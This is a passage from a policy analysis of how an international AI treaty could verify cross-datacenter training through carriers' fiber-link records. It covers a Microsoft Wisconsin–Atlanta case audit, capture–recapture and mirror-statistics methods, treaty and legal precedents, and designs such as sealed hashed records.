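Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Atlanta is a good case for this test because the company has confirmed that it exists but revealed few details. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that the dedicated network lets multiple sites cooperate on "nearly real-time model training". It designed the sites to support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. Its announcements don't give the route, the carriers, the number of fibers, or the capacity between the two sites.

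The best public capacity figure comes from outside analysts and describes planned capacity, not measured lit capacity. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) reports that Microsoft planned to connect its major AI regions at over 300 terabits per second, with room to grow above 10 petabits per second. It's unclear whether this applies to each link or to the whole network. If it applies to the Wisconsin–Atlanta link, six fiber pairs equipped as Epoch AI assumes would be enough at first, and about 195 pairs would provide 10 petabits per second. At 300 terabits per second, the two sites could exchange the gradient of a 100-trillion-parameter model in about five seconds.

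The date the link was first used is also unclear. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025 and Microsoft announced the link in November, but the first Wisconsin datacenter wasn't finished. Microsoft started up equipment there in April 2026 and announced on June 23 that the facility was fully operational (Microsoft, 2026). The network may have carried test traffic earlier or connected Atlanta to older sites. But the two Fairwater sites could hardly have trained a model together at full scale before spring 2026, so a verifier who took the announcement as the date of first use would be off by about five months or more.

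The endpoints are easier to establish, though not from telecom records. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI supercomputers, places the Georgia site west of Fayetteville, near Trilith Studios, and cites an online map of the power grid for the high-voltage line that feeds it. The site's developer, QTS, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not disclose customers (*Microsoft’s newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus*, 2025). The county development authority declined to comment. Someone who searched local files only for "Microsoft" could therefore miss the building.

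Four web searches on December 4, 2026, limited to titles and excerpts, found no carrier announcement that named the Wisconsin–Atlanta link. They did produce some leads:

- Microsoft (2024) chose Lumen to supply existing fiber, as well as new fiber on old and new routes, for connections between its datacenters. The announcement names no routes or endpoints, but it makes Lumen an obvious carrier to ask.
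- Bandwidth IG, a dark-fiber company, has a network in Fayette County, where the Atlanta site is located. Lightwave's *Bandwidth IG’s Greater Atlanta fiber expansion targets data center growth* mentions Microsoft as one of several companies building datacenters in the area, which doesn't show that Microsoft is a customer.
- The Heartland Fiber Project, a planned 2,000-mile network expansion between Denver and Chicago, passes through Wisconsin and is meant for hyperscalers, according to Lightwave's *DCN, Range, and WIN Technology Heartland Fiber Project address rural AI hyperscaler*. Construction was due to begin in summer 2026, too late for a link that Microsoft announced in November 2025. Microsoft could still lease fiber on it later.

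Another search that day, also limited to excerpts, found no construction permit naming a Microsoft route. Highway files are a promising place to look next because they could reveal a private cable that no telecom filing covers. For example, a direct route from Wisconsin to Atlanta could cross Indiana, where an agreement held by the Indiana Department of Administration defines an eight-foot-wide strip at the outer edge of highway land as a fiber corridor.

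The table shows the state of the audit. The searches did not cover the filing systems of the FCC, Wisconsin or Georgia, or network maps, so it is unknown whether those sources contain relevant records.

| Record | Scope of the check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's statements | Microsoft's announcements of November 2025 and June 2026 | Both sites, intended users and a national total of fiber miles; no route or capacity |
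| Carrier announcements | Four web searches, December 4, 2026, titles and excerpts only | None naming the link |
| Construction permits | One web search, December 4, 2026, excerpts only | None naming a Microsoft route |
| FCC filings | Not searched | Unknown; a private domestic link needs no section 214 application |
| Wisconsin and Georgia filings | Not searched | Unknown |
| Network maps | Not searched | Unknown; InterTubes dates from 2015 and leaves out carriers' customers |

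Even the empty results are weak evidence, because many permit files are in county offices or databases that web search engines don't cover, and a permit may name only a contractor or carrier. A full audit would search each agency's own system for Microsoft, QTS, Lumen and the companies Lumen has absorbed. It would also have to include old files, because some of the network's cables are older.

### Estimating what two lists both miss

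Capture–recapture, a method for counting animals, can estimate how many unknown links there are, which looking up known links can't reveal. To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

Two separate records can take the place of the two catches. Suppose a verifier finds 40 links in carriers' returns to the regulator and 30 in a collection of wholesale contracts, and 20 links appear in both. The verifier has then found 50 different links. Two thirds of the links in the contracts also appear in the returns, so the returns probably include about two thirds of all links. If 40 links are two thirds of the total, the total is 60:

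*estimated total = links in the first list × links in the second list ÷ links in both = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60*

| | In the contracts | Not in the contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the returns | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Not in the returns | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |

About ten links are therefore missing from both lists. This estimate is uncertain because the numbers are small. A 95 percent range for the total is about 50 to 70 links, so the two lists together could be missing anywhere from none to 20.

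The estimate is also sensitive to mistakes in matching the lists. If the verifier failed to recognize five of the 20 shared links, the estimated total would rise to 80 and the estimated number of links missing from both lists to 25. Company names can easily cause this mistake. According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Big Fiber’s $250M financing deal to buildout dark fiber routes* (2026), Bandwidth IG became BIG Fiber in May 2025, so an old permit and a new contract for the same cable may name different companies. Matching by city would instead make the estimate too low, because two different links between Chicago and Atlanta would look like one.

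The formula also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a link in one list is no more or less likely than any other link to be in the other. This assumption is the method's main weakness here. Suppose there are another 40 links that AI companies built for themselves. Carriers don't report them and no wholesale contract covers them, so the lists still contain 40 and 30 links with 20 in common. The formula still gives 60, but the true total is 100. The verifier couldn't detect the error from the two lists, and longer lists of the same kinds wouldn't help.

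A milder version of the problem arises when large, well-known links tend to appear in both lists while small ones appear in neither. The overlap then makes the lists look more complete than they are. Lists can also share a source. In June 2026 WTAQ, a Wisconsin radio station, described Microsoft's campus in the state as part of a training supercomputer spread over several locations. The report relied on Microsoft officials for at least some of its information, so it shouldn't count as a second, independent source for the link.

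Some lists overlap too little because of how their compilers divide the work. In the FCC's special access collection, for example, the holder of an IRU, rather than the fiber's owner, was generally supposed to report the fiber. A verifier who compared the owners' returns with the holders' returns would find few links in common and so greatly overestimate the total number of links.

The best remedy is to choose lists that miss links for different reasons. Digging permits, for example, can include private links that carriers' returns omit, though they don't help much in finding a cable its owner bought years ago. For that, a verifier could use equipment makers' sales records, since even an old cable needs equipment at its ends. With a third list, a statistician can also test whether some pairs of lists overlap more than chance would predict, but a link missing from all three for the same reason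 would still go undetected.

The US Census Bureau faces the same difficulty when it estimates how many people a census missed. It compares the census with a separate survey, but some men tend to be missing from both. The Bureau has corrected for this using the ratio of men to women implied by birth and death records. A verifier could use equipment sales in a similar way. If manufacturers had sold enough long-distance ports for 90 links of a certain size, but the estimate from the lists was only 60, the verifier would have to find out where the remaining ports went. They might be spares or on private links.

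### Comparing both sides of a transaction

A carrier that sells a link sends an invoice, and the buyer records a payment. If the verifier can see both companies' records, an invoice or payment with no match in the other company's records suggests a missing entry. Unlike capture–recapture, this comparison can identify a particular link.

Carriers also hand traffic to each other. Suppose one carrier takes a customer's traffic from Wisconsin to an exchange in Chicago, and another takes it on to Atlanta. The first carrier's records show 12 channels of 400 gigabits per second going to the second carrier, whose records show only eight arriving. The other four, totaling 1.6 terabits per second, may end in Chicago or continue with a third carrier, or the second carrier may have left them out of its records. The exchange operator can help settle this because it normally installs the cables between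 the two carriers' equipment and bills for them.

Economists have long compared trade data in this way and call the paired figures mirror statistics. One country's reported exports to another should equal the other's reported imports from it, but they seldom do. Part of the difference arises because most countries include freight and insurance in the value of their imports but not of their exports. To adjust for this, the International Monetary Fund long assumed that the import figure would be 10 percent higher, and later reduced the allowance to 6 percent.

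Other discrepancies are much larger. In 2017 the United States reported about $505 billion of imports from China, while China reported about $430 billion of exports to the United States. In 2024 the American figure was the lower one, at about $439 billion compared with about $525 billion reported by China. The gap was roughly 15 percent of the higher figure in both years. Freight doesn't explain either gap, because the American figures exclude it.

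Goods shipped through Hong Kong explain part of the earlier gap. Chinese exporters often listed Hong Kong as the destination, while American customs recorded China as the origin. The United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, which gave importers a reason to understate what they bought. Small parcels exempt from normal customs reporting probably also lowered the American figure.

Mirror statistics can detect evasion, though they can't prove it in a single case. In a 2004 paper, the economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The gap between the two figures was about 3 percent larger for each additional percentage point of tax. There is no obvious reason for ordinary bookkeeping errors to grow with the tax rate.

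For links, the number of channels, their speed, and their start and end dates are better to compare than payments. Both sides should have the same count, so even one missing channel needs an explanation. Payments can differ for innocent reasons. A customer may pay for a 20-year IRU at the start while the carrier spreads the revenue over the full term, and a reseller adds its own margin. Resale creates the same problem as trade through Hong Kong, because the carrier's records list the reseller as the customer and the final user's records list it as the supplier. The verifier needs the reseller's books to connect the two.

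Agreement is useful evidence only if the two sides keep their records separately. Since 1990 the United States and Canada have largely used each other's import data as their own export data, so their trade figures agree almost by definition. Likewise, if a carrier copies its circuit list from the customer's order, the list is a poor check on the customer. Two companies that both want to hide a link can also leave it out of their records.

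A private network has no carrier invoices to compare, but its owner still buys cable, construction work and transmission equipment, so the verifier can compare those suppliers' invoices with the owner's inventory. If an equipment maker delivered 200 ports to a datacenter and the owner listed only 120, an inspector would know to look for the other 80. If the owner made its own equipment, the verifier would have to use invoices from the suppliers of lasers and other parts instead.

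### Why links are missing or wrongly recorded

Most telecom records omit privately owned links, though some traces can remain. Facebook built a 150-mile fiber backbone across Indiana mainly to connect its datacenters, and was open to leasing spare capacity to local and regional companies, according to Government Technology's *Facebook is building a 150 mile fiber backbone across Indiana*. If a local carrier leased some of it, that carrier's records could show where part of the cable runs, but not how much capacity Facebook used for itself.

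Resale hides who is using a link and can also make one link look like several. If a carrier sells an IRU to a second company, which sells a wavelength to a third, all three may list the same route, and a verifier who added up their lists would overcount the capacity.

Unlit fiber is more often missing from the capacity figures than from the list of routes. A customer that holds 12 fiber pairs and has lit only two can later raise the link's capacity sixfold without changing its contract with the carrier. A sample of known links should therefore include some whose equipment the verifier can inspect to compare the recorded capacity with the actual capacity.

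Other entries were accurate when made but are now outdated. Zayo later confirmed that Nvidia was the unnamed main customer of its 8,000-mile program, according to Fierce Network's *Zayo confirms Nvidia as its new ‘monster' customer*. A verifier who searched only in April 2026 would still list the customer as unknown. Repeating the same search every few months also shows how long new links take to appear, so the verifier knows how much to trust a recent empty result.

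False entries can be honest mistakes. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft had installed more than 120,000 miles of fiber-optic cable "at the facility" in Atlanta, but Microsoft had given that figure for fiber miles across the United States. A database built from news reports could assign a whole national network to one site. Deliberate false entries are harder to find because whoever writes them will try to make them plausible, for instance by listing an exchange near the real datacenter as the end of the link. Looking up known links won't reveal these entries if the owners of the known links have no reason to lie about them. A better check is to compare an entry with the records of whoever operates the next stretch of fiber.

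### Links that carry other traffic

The records can also lead a verifier to suspect training where there is none, because other work can use the same fiber and equipment. Cloud companies make backups, move stored files, and copy customers' data between datacenters so that a service can continue if one site fails. They also run inference, the use of finished AI models to answer requests, at several sites and may send requests to whichever site has free chips.

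Microsoft designed its network to carry several kinds of AI work. The network links the Fairwater sites to older supercomputers and the company's other cloud datacenters, and Microsoft assigns work to the combined system as needed, such as pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and producing synthetic training data. Even a complete record of the Wisconsin–Atlanta link would therefore not show how much of its capacity went to one training run on a given day.

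False alarms are a serious problem because most high-capacity links have nothing to do with joint training. Suppose a circuit list contains 1,000 large links between datacenters, and 50 of them carry training traffic between AI sites. A screening method that flags 90 percent of those 50 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others would produce 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Now suppose the verifier first removes every link that doesn't join two known AI sites, leaving 100 links that include all 50 carrying training traffic. The same method would then produce 45 correct alarms and five false ones. Accurate endpoints can therefore matter more than a precise capacity figure, but filtering by endpoint also removes any link to an AI site the verifier doesn't know about.

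Traffic measurements can narrow the list further, if the verifier can get them. Synchronous training sends roughly equal amounts in both directions, in regular bursts, for weeks. A backup mostly goes one way, often at night, and inference traffic tends to rise and fall with users' working hours. These patterns aren't conclusive, because two copies of a busy database can also exchange similar amounts in both directions, and a developer can spread training traffic evenly over time. A verifier who looked only for equal traffic would also miss reinforcement learning, in which most of the data may go one way.

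## Whether a treaty could require carriers to disclose

A treaty binds states, so it can't directly require a private carrier to report. Instead, each state promises to pass a law requiring carriers to report to a national authority, which shares some or all of the reports with an international body. Under such a treaty, Light Source would report its St. Louis–Tulsa route to an American agency because an American statute required it. If the report never arrived, the other members would hold the United States responsible.

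Any of these stages can cause delay. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law to carry it out until October 1998. American chemical companies filed their first declarations in 2000, about three years late.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct verification, in which a state or international body examines the activity itself, from indirect verification, in which it relies on domestic regulators. Verification through carrier reports would mostly be indirect. The international body wouldn't have to deal with thousands of carriers, but it would have to trust each regulator to pass on what it collected.

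### What AI treaty proposals ask about networks

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires each state to submit a register of its large chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register must include the chips' locations, types, quantities and "associated interconnects". The draft doesn't define that phrase, which could include fiber that leaves the building or could mean only connections within a cluster. An appendix lists eleven ways to find chips, including chip sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers, but it doesn't list carrier records.

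The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team wrote the draft, later studied secret training across many small groups of chips. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes limiting any unregistered group to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which it estimates would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many groups. MIRI expects missing chips, inspections or leaks by technicians to expose the rest. Carrier records would add little here, because the groups could use ordinary internet connections.

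*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. The taps would intercept data between chips. None of the layers places a duty on carriers, though an intelligence agency might obtain their records by its own means. Carrier records could help confirm that nobody has a hidden AI datacenter, which is one of the proposal's goals, because a hidden site that took part in synchronous training would need a great deal of fiber.

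Harack and colleagues say a verification scheme might include telecommunications systems, but they don't propose a duty for carriers when discussing them. They assume that training across several sites will lose little efficiency, so even small datacenters need oversight. Their main network proposal is a "digital perimeter", a boundary around a datacenter that data can't cross without the verifier noticing.

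Other proposals also focus on the datacenter or on different kinds of records. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and an external one fast enough to carry a finished model's answers but too slow for gradients. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports a test of a prototype of such speed limits and calls them promising, but acknowledges major downsides. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests looking for unusual patterns in energy use, hardware imports and financial transactions.

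Measuring traffic at the datacenter makes sense, because a carrier usually doesn't know what its customer's traffic is for. But inspectors can attach a tap only at a site they know about, and a carrier's records might show a large fiber lease to an undeclared building.

The draft treaty already uses sales records from chip suppliers, and a short, similar clause could require states to collect carrier records of the endpoints, fiber counts and start dates of links to large datacenters. Even without that clause, a carrier's engineer could report a hidden link, because the treaty's whistleblower article protects suppliers as well as employees and voids any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation.

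### Reports from industry: chemicals and nuclear equipment

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for making innocent private companies report regularly. Each member must designate a national authority and apply the rules to companies on its territory. Each member must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of certain ordinary organic chemicals, because someone could convert such a plant to make weapons. A carrier would be in a similar position, since only a few of the many uses of its fiber would matter to an AI treaty.

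For some chemicals, members declare production in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Carriers could report capacity the same way. Ranges of 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 terabits per second would hide a customer's exact purchase but still distinguish WhiteFiber's link from one of a few wavelengths.

The declarations go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members can mark them as confidential, the staff sign secrecy agreements, and a commission settles disputes over leaks. In 2023 the organization confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile. But Syria left parts of its chemical program out of its 2013 declaration and had to amend it repeatedly. Regular reports from industry can work well but may not expose a government that has decided to lie.

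The nuclear Additional Protocol deals more directly with hidden activity. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear program while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model protocol that requires states to report on much more than nuclear material, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts, the buildings on nuclear sites and exports of specialized equipment. A secret program would need these things, and the same argument supports requiring reports on fiber.

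Under the protocol, inspectors can visit some places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. The exporting state also reports shipments of listed equipment every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm them. An AI treaty could similarly allow one state's report of a cross-border link to be checked with the state at the other end.

More than 140 states have brought an additional protocol into force, but if a company does sensitive nuclear research without government involvement, the state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to report it. A clause like that for carriers would give a government an easy excuse for missing records. States can also stop cooperating. Iran had applied the protocol provisionally, but stopped in February 2021, and the IAEA lost access to much of the information it had been receiving.

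### Orders for records, and automatic exchange

The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is a precedent for asking about one particular link. Each member must let its authorities order anyone on its territory to hand over specified computer data. Authorities must also be able to order a service provider to hand over subscriber information, including the type and dates of the service, billing details, and what the service agreement shows about where the communications equipment is installed. An order could produce several of the six facts. Because an order for computer data can go to anyone on the member's territory, it could also reach the owner of a private network.

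These powers apply only to specific criminal investigations, so an AI treaty could use them only if its members made secret joint training a crime. No international body receives the data. A foreign investigator has to ask the government of the country where the records are. A 2014 assessment by the convention's committee found that answers usually took six to 24 months, while Epoch AI's hypothetical training run takes only 100 days.

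The United Nations adopted a cybercrime convention in December 2024, with production orders similar to those in the Budapest Convention. China and Russia have signed it, though they never joined the Budapest Convention. They evidently accept, at least in principle, that a treaty can require them to have the power to demand carriers' records. An obligation to hand those records to an international inspector would go much further.

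The Common Reporting Standard, which governments use to detect hidden foreign bank accounts, goes further because countries exchange the data without waiting for a request. Banks identify customers who are tax residents of another country and report their accounts once a year to the local tax authority, which sends the data to that other country. In 2023 governments exchanged information on about 134 million accounts holding roughly €12 trillion, so reporting on this scale is possible.

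The standard also helps address the problem of not knowing who is behind a contract. If a shell company opens an account, the bank often has to find out which people control it. An AI treaty could require carriers to ask customers which company will run computing jobs over a link, and require resellers to ask their own customers the same question. This would create new evidence, because carriers normally have no reason to record the final user. A customer could lie, but investigators could then check the false statement against the customer's other records.

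No central body collects the bank data. A country can refuse to send it to a partner that can't keep it safe, and other countries suspended exchanges with Bulgaria after hackers stole records from its tax authority in 2019. Leaks are a more serious danger for network data, because cable routes are harder to change than account numbers.

In a 2020 paper, the economists Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage estimated that the standard reduced foreigners' deposits in offshore centers by 11.5 percent. They also found signs that some of the money had moved to the United States, which hasn't joined. AI companies can't move a datacenter as easily as depositors can move money, but if only carriers had to report, a company could avoid the rule by building its own cable.

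| Precedent | Who supplies the data | Who receives them | Secrecy | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Companies, through a national authority | International organization | Confidential markings, secrecy agreements for staff | Regular industry reports, but Syria's declaration was incomplete |
| Additional Protocol | States, partly from companies' reports | IAEA | Agency rules on commercial and industrial secrets | Wide membership, but Iran stopped applying it |
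| Cybercrime conventions | Anyone who receives an order | National investigators, and foreign ones on request | Domestic law and conditions set by the state that answers | Six to 24 months for many foreign requests under the Budapest Convention |
| Common Reporting Standard | Banks, through the local tax authority | Tax authority of the customer's home country | Checks on the recipient's data security | About 134 million accounts in 2023, but not the United States |

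### Obstacles in American law

Section 222 of the US Communications Act (47 USC 222) protects "customer proprietary network information". The term covers the quantity, technical configuration, type, destination, location and amount of use of a customer's telecom service, which is largely the information a verifier wants. A carrier generally may disclose it only with the customer's approval, when the law requires it, or for purposes such as providing the service and billing for it.

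A treaty alone might not count as such a requirement. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that courts can't enforce a treaty as domestic law unless it takes effect directly or Congress has passed a law to implement it. Congress should therefore pass a statute that specifies what carriers must report and how that duty relates to the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers of public communications services may tell the government about their customers.

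Section 222 may not protect a dark-fiber lease, because it covers information a carrier obtains by providing a telecom service, and a private lease may not count as one. The main obstacle to disclosure would then be the contract's confidentiality clause, but contracts such as Qwest's agreement with Frontier already allow disclosures that the law requires.

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, limits how the government can demand business records. Rules that require companies to report a fixed set of facts are fairly safe from challenge. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large transactions. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for records of where a person's mobile phone had been, but called its decision narrow. Records of a fiber link between two company buildings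 reveal far less about anyone's private life.

Demanding records on the spot is legally riskier. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. In 2019 a federal judge temporarily blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb and similar companies hand over data on their hosts every month. An American law on links between AI datacenters should therefore limit the number of facts it demands, state why each is necessary and let a carrier challenge an order quickly. The law could require the carrier to preserve its records during the challenge.

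Companies will also object, reasonably, that the reports contain trade secrets, since a list of a developer's links could show competitors where it plans to expand. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts confidential business information from public records requests, and Congress could copy that exemption. The international body also does not need prices, which are a poor measure of capacity.

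The draft treaty requires its technical body to protect commercial secrets, but also to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A German carrier that reported its customers' routes would in effect be reporting them to two foreign governments with large intelligence services. Germany would have good reason to refuse unless the treaty let the technical body withhold routes and customer names that the two governments didn't need.

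### Telecom treaties, military circuits and state secrets

The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) requires members to protect the secrecy of international correspondence. This applies to what people send, and a report on a link's endpoints and capacity wouldn't reveal any messages. The article on secrecy also lets members pass correspondence to the authorities in order to carry out "international conventions to which they are parties". An AI treaty could therefore require some inspection of traffic without violating the article.

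Under the World Trade Organization's services agreement, members don't have to provide confidential information if disclosure would harm legitimate commercial interests. A separate clause protects information that a member considers essential to its security. These clauses limit only what the trade agreement itself can require, so states can still accept a duty to disclose in another treaty. The trade rules would be a greater problem if a country required only foreign carriers to report, because it could then face a discrimination complaint.

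Military circuits are harder to deal with because armed forces lease lines from ordinary carriers, and a complete circuit list could show an enemy which cables to cut. A treaty could leave out most military lines by requiring reports only on links to large datacenters. Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive military sites where possible.

That still leaves military datacenters with AI chips. The United States reserved the right to exclude activities of direct national-security significance from its version of the Additional Protocol. Other countries could tolerate this because they already knew the United States had nuclear weapons. The same exclusion would leave a much larger gap in an AI treaty, because the armed forces might be running the prohibited training. The draft treaty instead allows different methods at sensitive sites. For example,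 inspectors could count the strands that enter a military datacenter and check that each one ends at a sealed device that limits its speed, without learning where the cable goes.

State secrecy laws can block reports even from a willing carrier, and China's would. But a government can agree to share a secret with a treaty partner while keeping it from everyone else. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons included a classified agreement on exchanging the coordinates and site diagrams of strategic arms. Two governments that could exchange the locations of their missiles could presumably exchange a list of fiber links, if they wanted the treaty to work.

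### Routine reports above a threshold

Carriers could regularly report every link above a certain capacity. The authority would get endpoints and start dates without having to suspect anyone first, and could compare the reports with the chip register to find large links to undeclared buildings.

Developers could evade a threshold that applies to each contract separately by splitting their purchases. Suppose the threshold is one terabit per second, and a developer wants the 1.2 terabits per second that low-communication training might need for a very large model. The developer could buy one 400-gigabit wavelength from each of three carriers, and none of them would have to report it. American law has addressed the same problem in banking for decades by requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and making it a crime for customers to split a payment to avoid the report. A disclosure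 law could require customers to add up their purchases between each pair of sites, and require carriers to report individual wavelengths, even those well below the threshold.

For dark fiber, the threshold should apply to potential capacity, since the carrier often doesn't know how much the customer has lit. A single pair can carry about 20 terabits per second, so carriers would have to report nearly every long-distance lease. They could do this from their contracts and as-built drawings, but the reports would include a lot of fiber that has nothing to do with AI.

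Routine reports therefore produce the map that is most useful and also most dangerous if leaked. If carriers reported only links to registered AI sites, a leak would do less damage, but the reports couldn't reveal a hidden site. A national authority could keep the full map and send the international body only the links that seemed to connect large datacenters, but the international body would then have to trust the authority's selection.

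### Questions about named sites

A verifier could instead ask carriers whether they supply any link between two particular buildings. The carrier would disclose much less information, and a court could review the request more easily. The answer could also be more detailed than a routine report, with strand numbers, drawings and maintenance notices.

The draft treaty's procedure for resolving disputes could handle such questions. A state that receives a concern must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification. Either deadline would be fast enough to catch a 100-day training run, unless the verifier had to repeat the question for many carriers in turn.

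Asking a carrier about a pair of sites reveals what the verifier suspects, and the owner could disconnect the link before an inspector arrives. The verifier could disguise the question by asking about 20 pairs when only one is of interest, but carriers would then have to disclose the links between the other 19 unnecessarily. For a similar problem with data on electrical grids, Harack and colleagues suggest using a secure computing facility to compare one state's declaration with the other's private estimates. They recommend further study because either side might still learn too much from the results.

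A "yes" from a carrier is strong evidence that a link exists, but a "no" means only that the carrier found nothing in its records. Between Portland and Seattle, 31 companies could all truthfully answer "no" while a developer ran its own cable between the two cities.

### Sealed records

With sealed records, the carrier commits to a circuit list without showing it to anyone. It runs the list through a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of characters, and gives the string to the international body. Any later change to the list would produce a different string. If the body has a reason to investigate, the carrier reveals the relevant record and the body checks that it matches the string.

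A carrier could set up its records so that it can reveal one without revealing the rest. It would hash each record separately, then hash the results together in pairs until only one string was left. To prove that a particular record was on a list of a million circuits, the carrier would need to supply only about 20 other hashes. It should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess the contents by hashing every possible pair of buildings and comparing the results. With 5,000 buildings, there are only about 12.5 million pairs, which a computer could hash in a few seconds.

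If the carrier sorted the list by endpoint before sealing it, it could also prove that a link wasn't on the list by opening the two records the link would have fallen between. The link could still exist, since the carrier could have left it off the list.

To test for omissions, an inspector could choose random ports in a carrier's equipment rooms and ask for the matching records. If the carrier had left out 5 percent of its circuits, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If it had left out a single circuit among 1,000, the chance would be only 6 percent. Inspectors should therefore concentrate on the rooms that serve AI sites, where they may be able to check every port.

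The rules for opening records matter as much as the cryptography. In the draft treaty, a challenge inspection requires consensus on a council that at first consists only of the United States and China. If the same rule applied to sealed records, either country could refuse to open its own carriers' lists. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because accusing another member is politically risky. Opening a few records at random every month would make each request less of an accusation.

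| Form | What the recipient sees | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine reports | All links above the threshold | Where reported fiber connects large sites, including undeclared ones | Split purchases, private cables and often lit capacity |
| Questions about named sites | Links between the named buildings | That a carrier's records include a particular link | Sites that nobody thought to ask about |
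| Sealed records | Nothing until a challenge, then selected records | What the carrier had recorded on a given date | Links the carrier left out before sealing |

### When the carrier belongs to the state

A state that owns its carriers could start routine reporting quickly, and customers' privacy rights would be a smaller obstacle than in the United States. But like other official records in such a country, the reports would mainly help find links that a company was hiding from the government, not links that the government itself was hiding.

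Questions about named sites have the same weakness. They also warn the government, which would see the question before the carrier answered and could prepare a consistent set of records. Even a prompt, detailed answer would therefore offer little reassurance.

Sealing the records would make it harder for the government to change its account later. It would have to decide which links to leave out before it knew which records the verifier would ask for. If a foreign equipment maker's invoices later showed more ports at a site than the sealed list did, the government couldn't add the missing ones unnoticed. But the verifier couldn't detect an omission from the sealed records alone, so the treaty should also require equipment makers and foreign customers to report their side of each transaction.

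State ownership makes it easier to assign responsibility. If a private carrier files a false report, its government can plausibly say that it was deceived. That excuse would be harder to defend if the government directed the carrier and checked its reports.

### When there is no carrier

Some of the largest links will run on cables that datacenter owners build for themselves. A disclosure duty that applied only to carriers would miss these links and give developers a reason to build more of them. The treaty should therefore place the main duty on whoever operates an AI datacenter and use carriers' reports as a check.

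For each cable that enters the building, the operator could declare the number of strands, where they lead, what equipment is attached to them and when it lit them. If tenants own the equipment, the operator would declare the cables and the tenants would declare what they had attached. Inspectors could then count the strands where the cables enter the building, which is far easier than searching hundreds of miles of cable route.

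In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping all the wires between a cluster and the outside world and hashing everything that passes. An auditor could later demand the original data for examination in a secure facility. This could provide evidence of what a link was used for, which carrier records can't. The method would be difficult to use on the largest links. At its full 136 terabits per second, WhiteFiber's link would carry about 1.5 exabytes a day, so its owner could probably keep the original data only briefly or in samples.

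The method also works only if every wire has a tap. Carriers' records could help by giving inspectors a separate count of the strands that lead to the building. If an operator declared 24 strands and two carriers had records of 36, inspectors would know to look for the other 12.

An operator that hides a whole datacenter won't declare its cables, so carriers would still have to report large links to buildings that aren't on the register. Neither the operator's declarations nor the carriers' reports would reveal a private cable to a hidden site, so a verifier would need other evidence, such as digging permits, equipment sales or a whistleblower.

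The penalties should be large enough to matter to an AI developer, which the FCC's fines for missing data weren't. For example, a national authority could have the power to order the owner of an undeclared link to switch it off. The treaty could also make failing to declare a link a violation in itself, similar to how Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate with verification. An inspector who found an undeclared cable between two AI sites would then have proof of a violation without having to show what the cable had carried.
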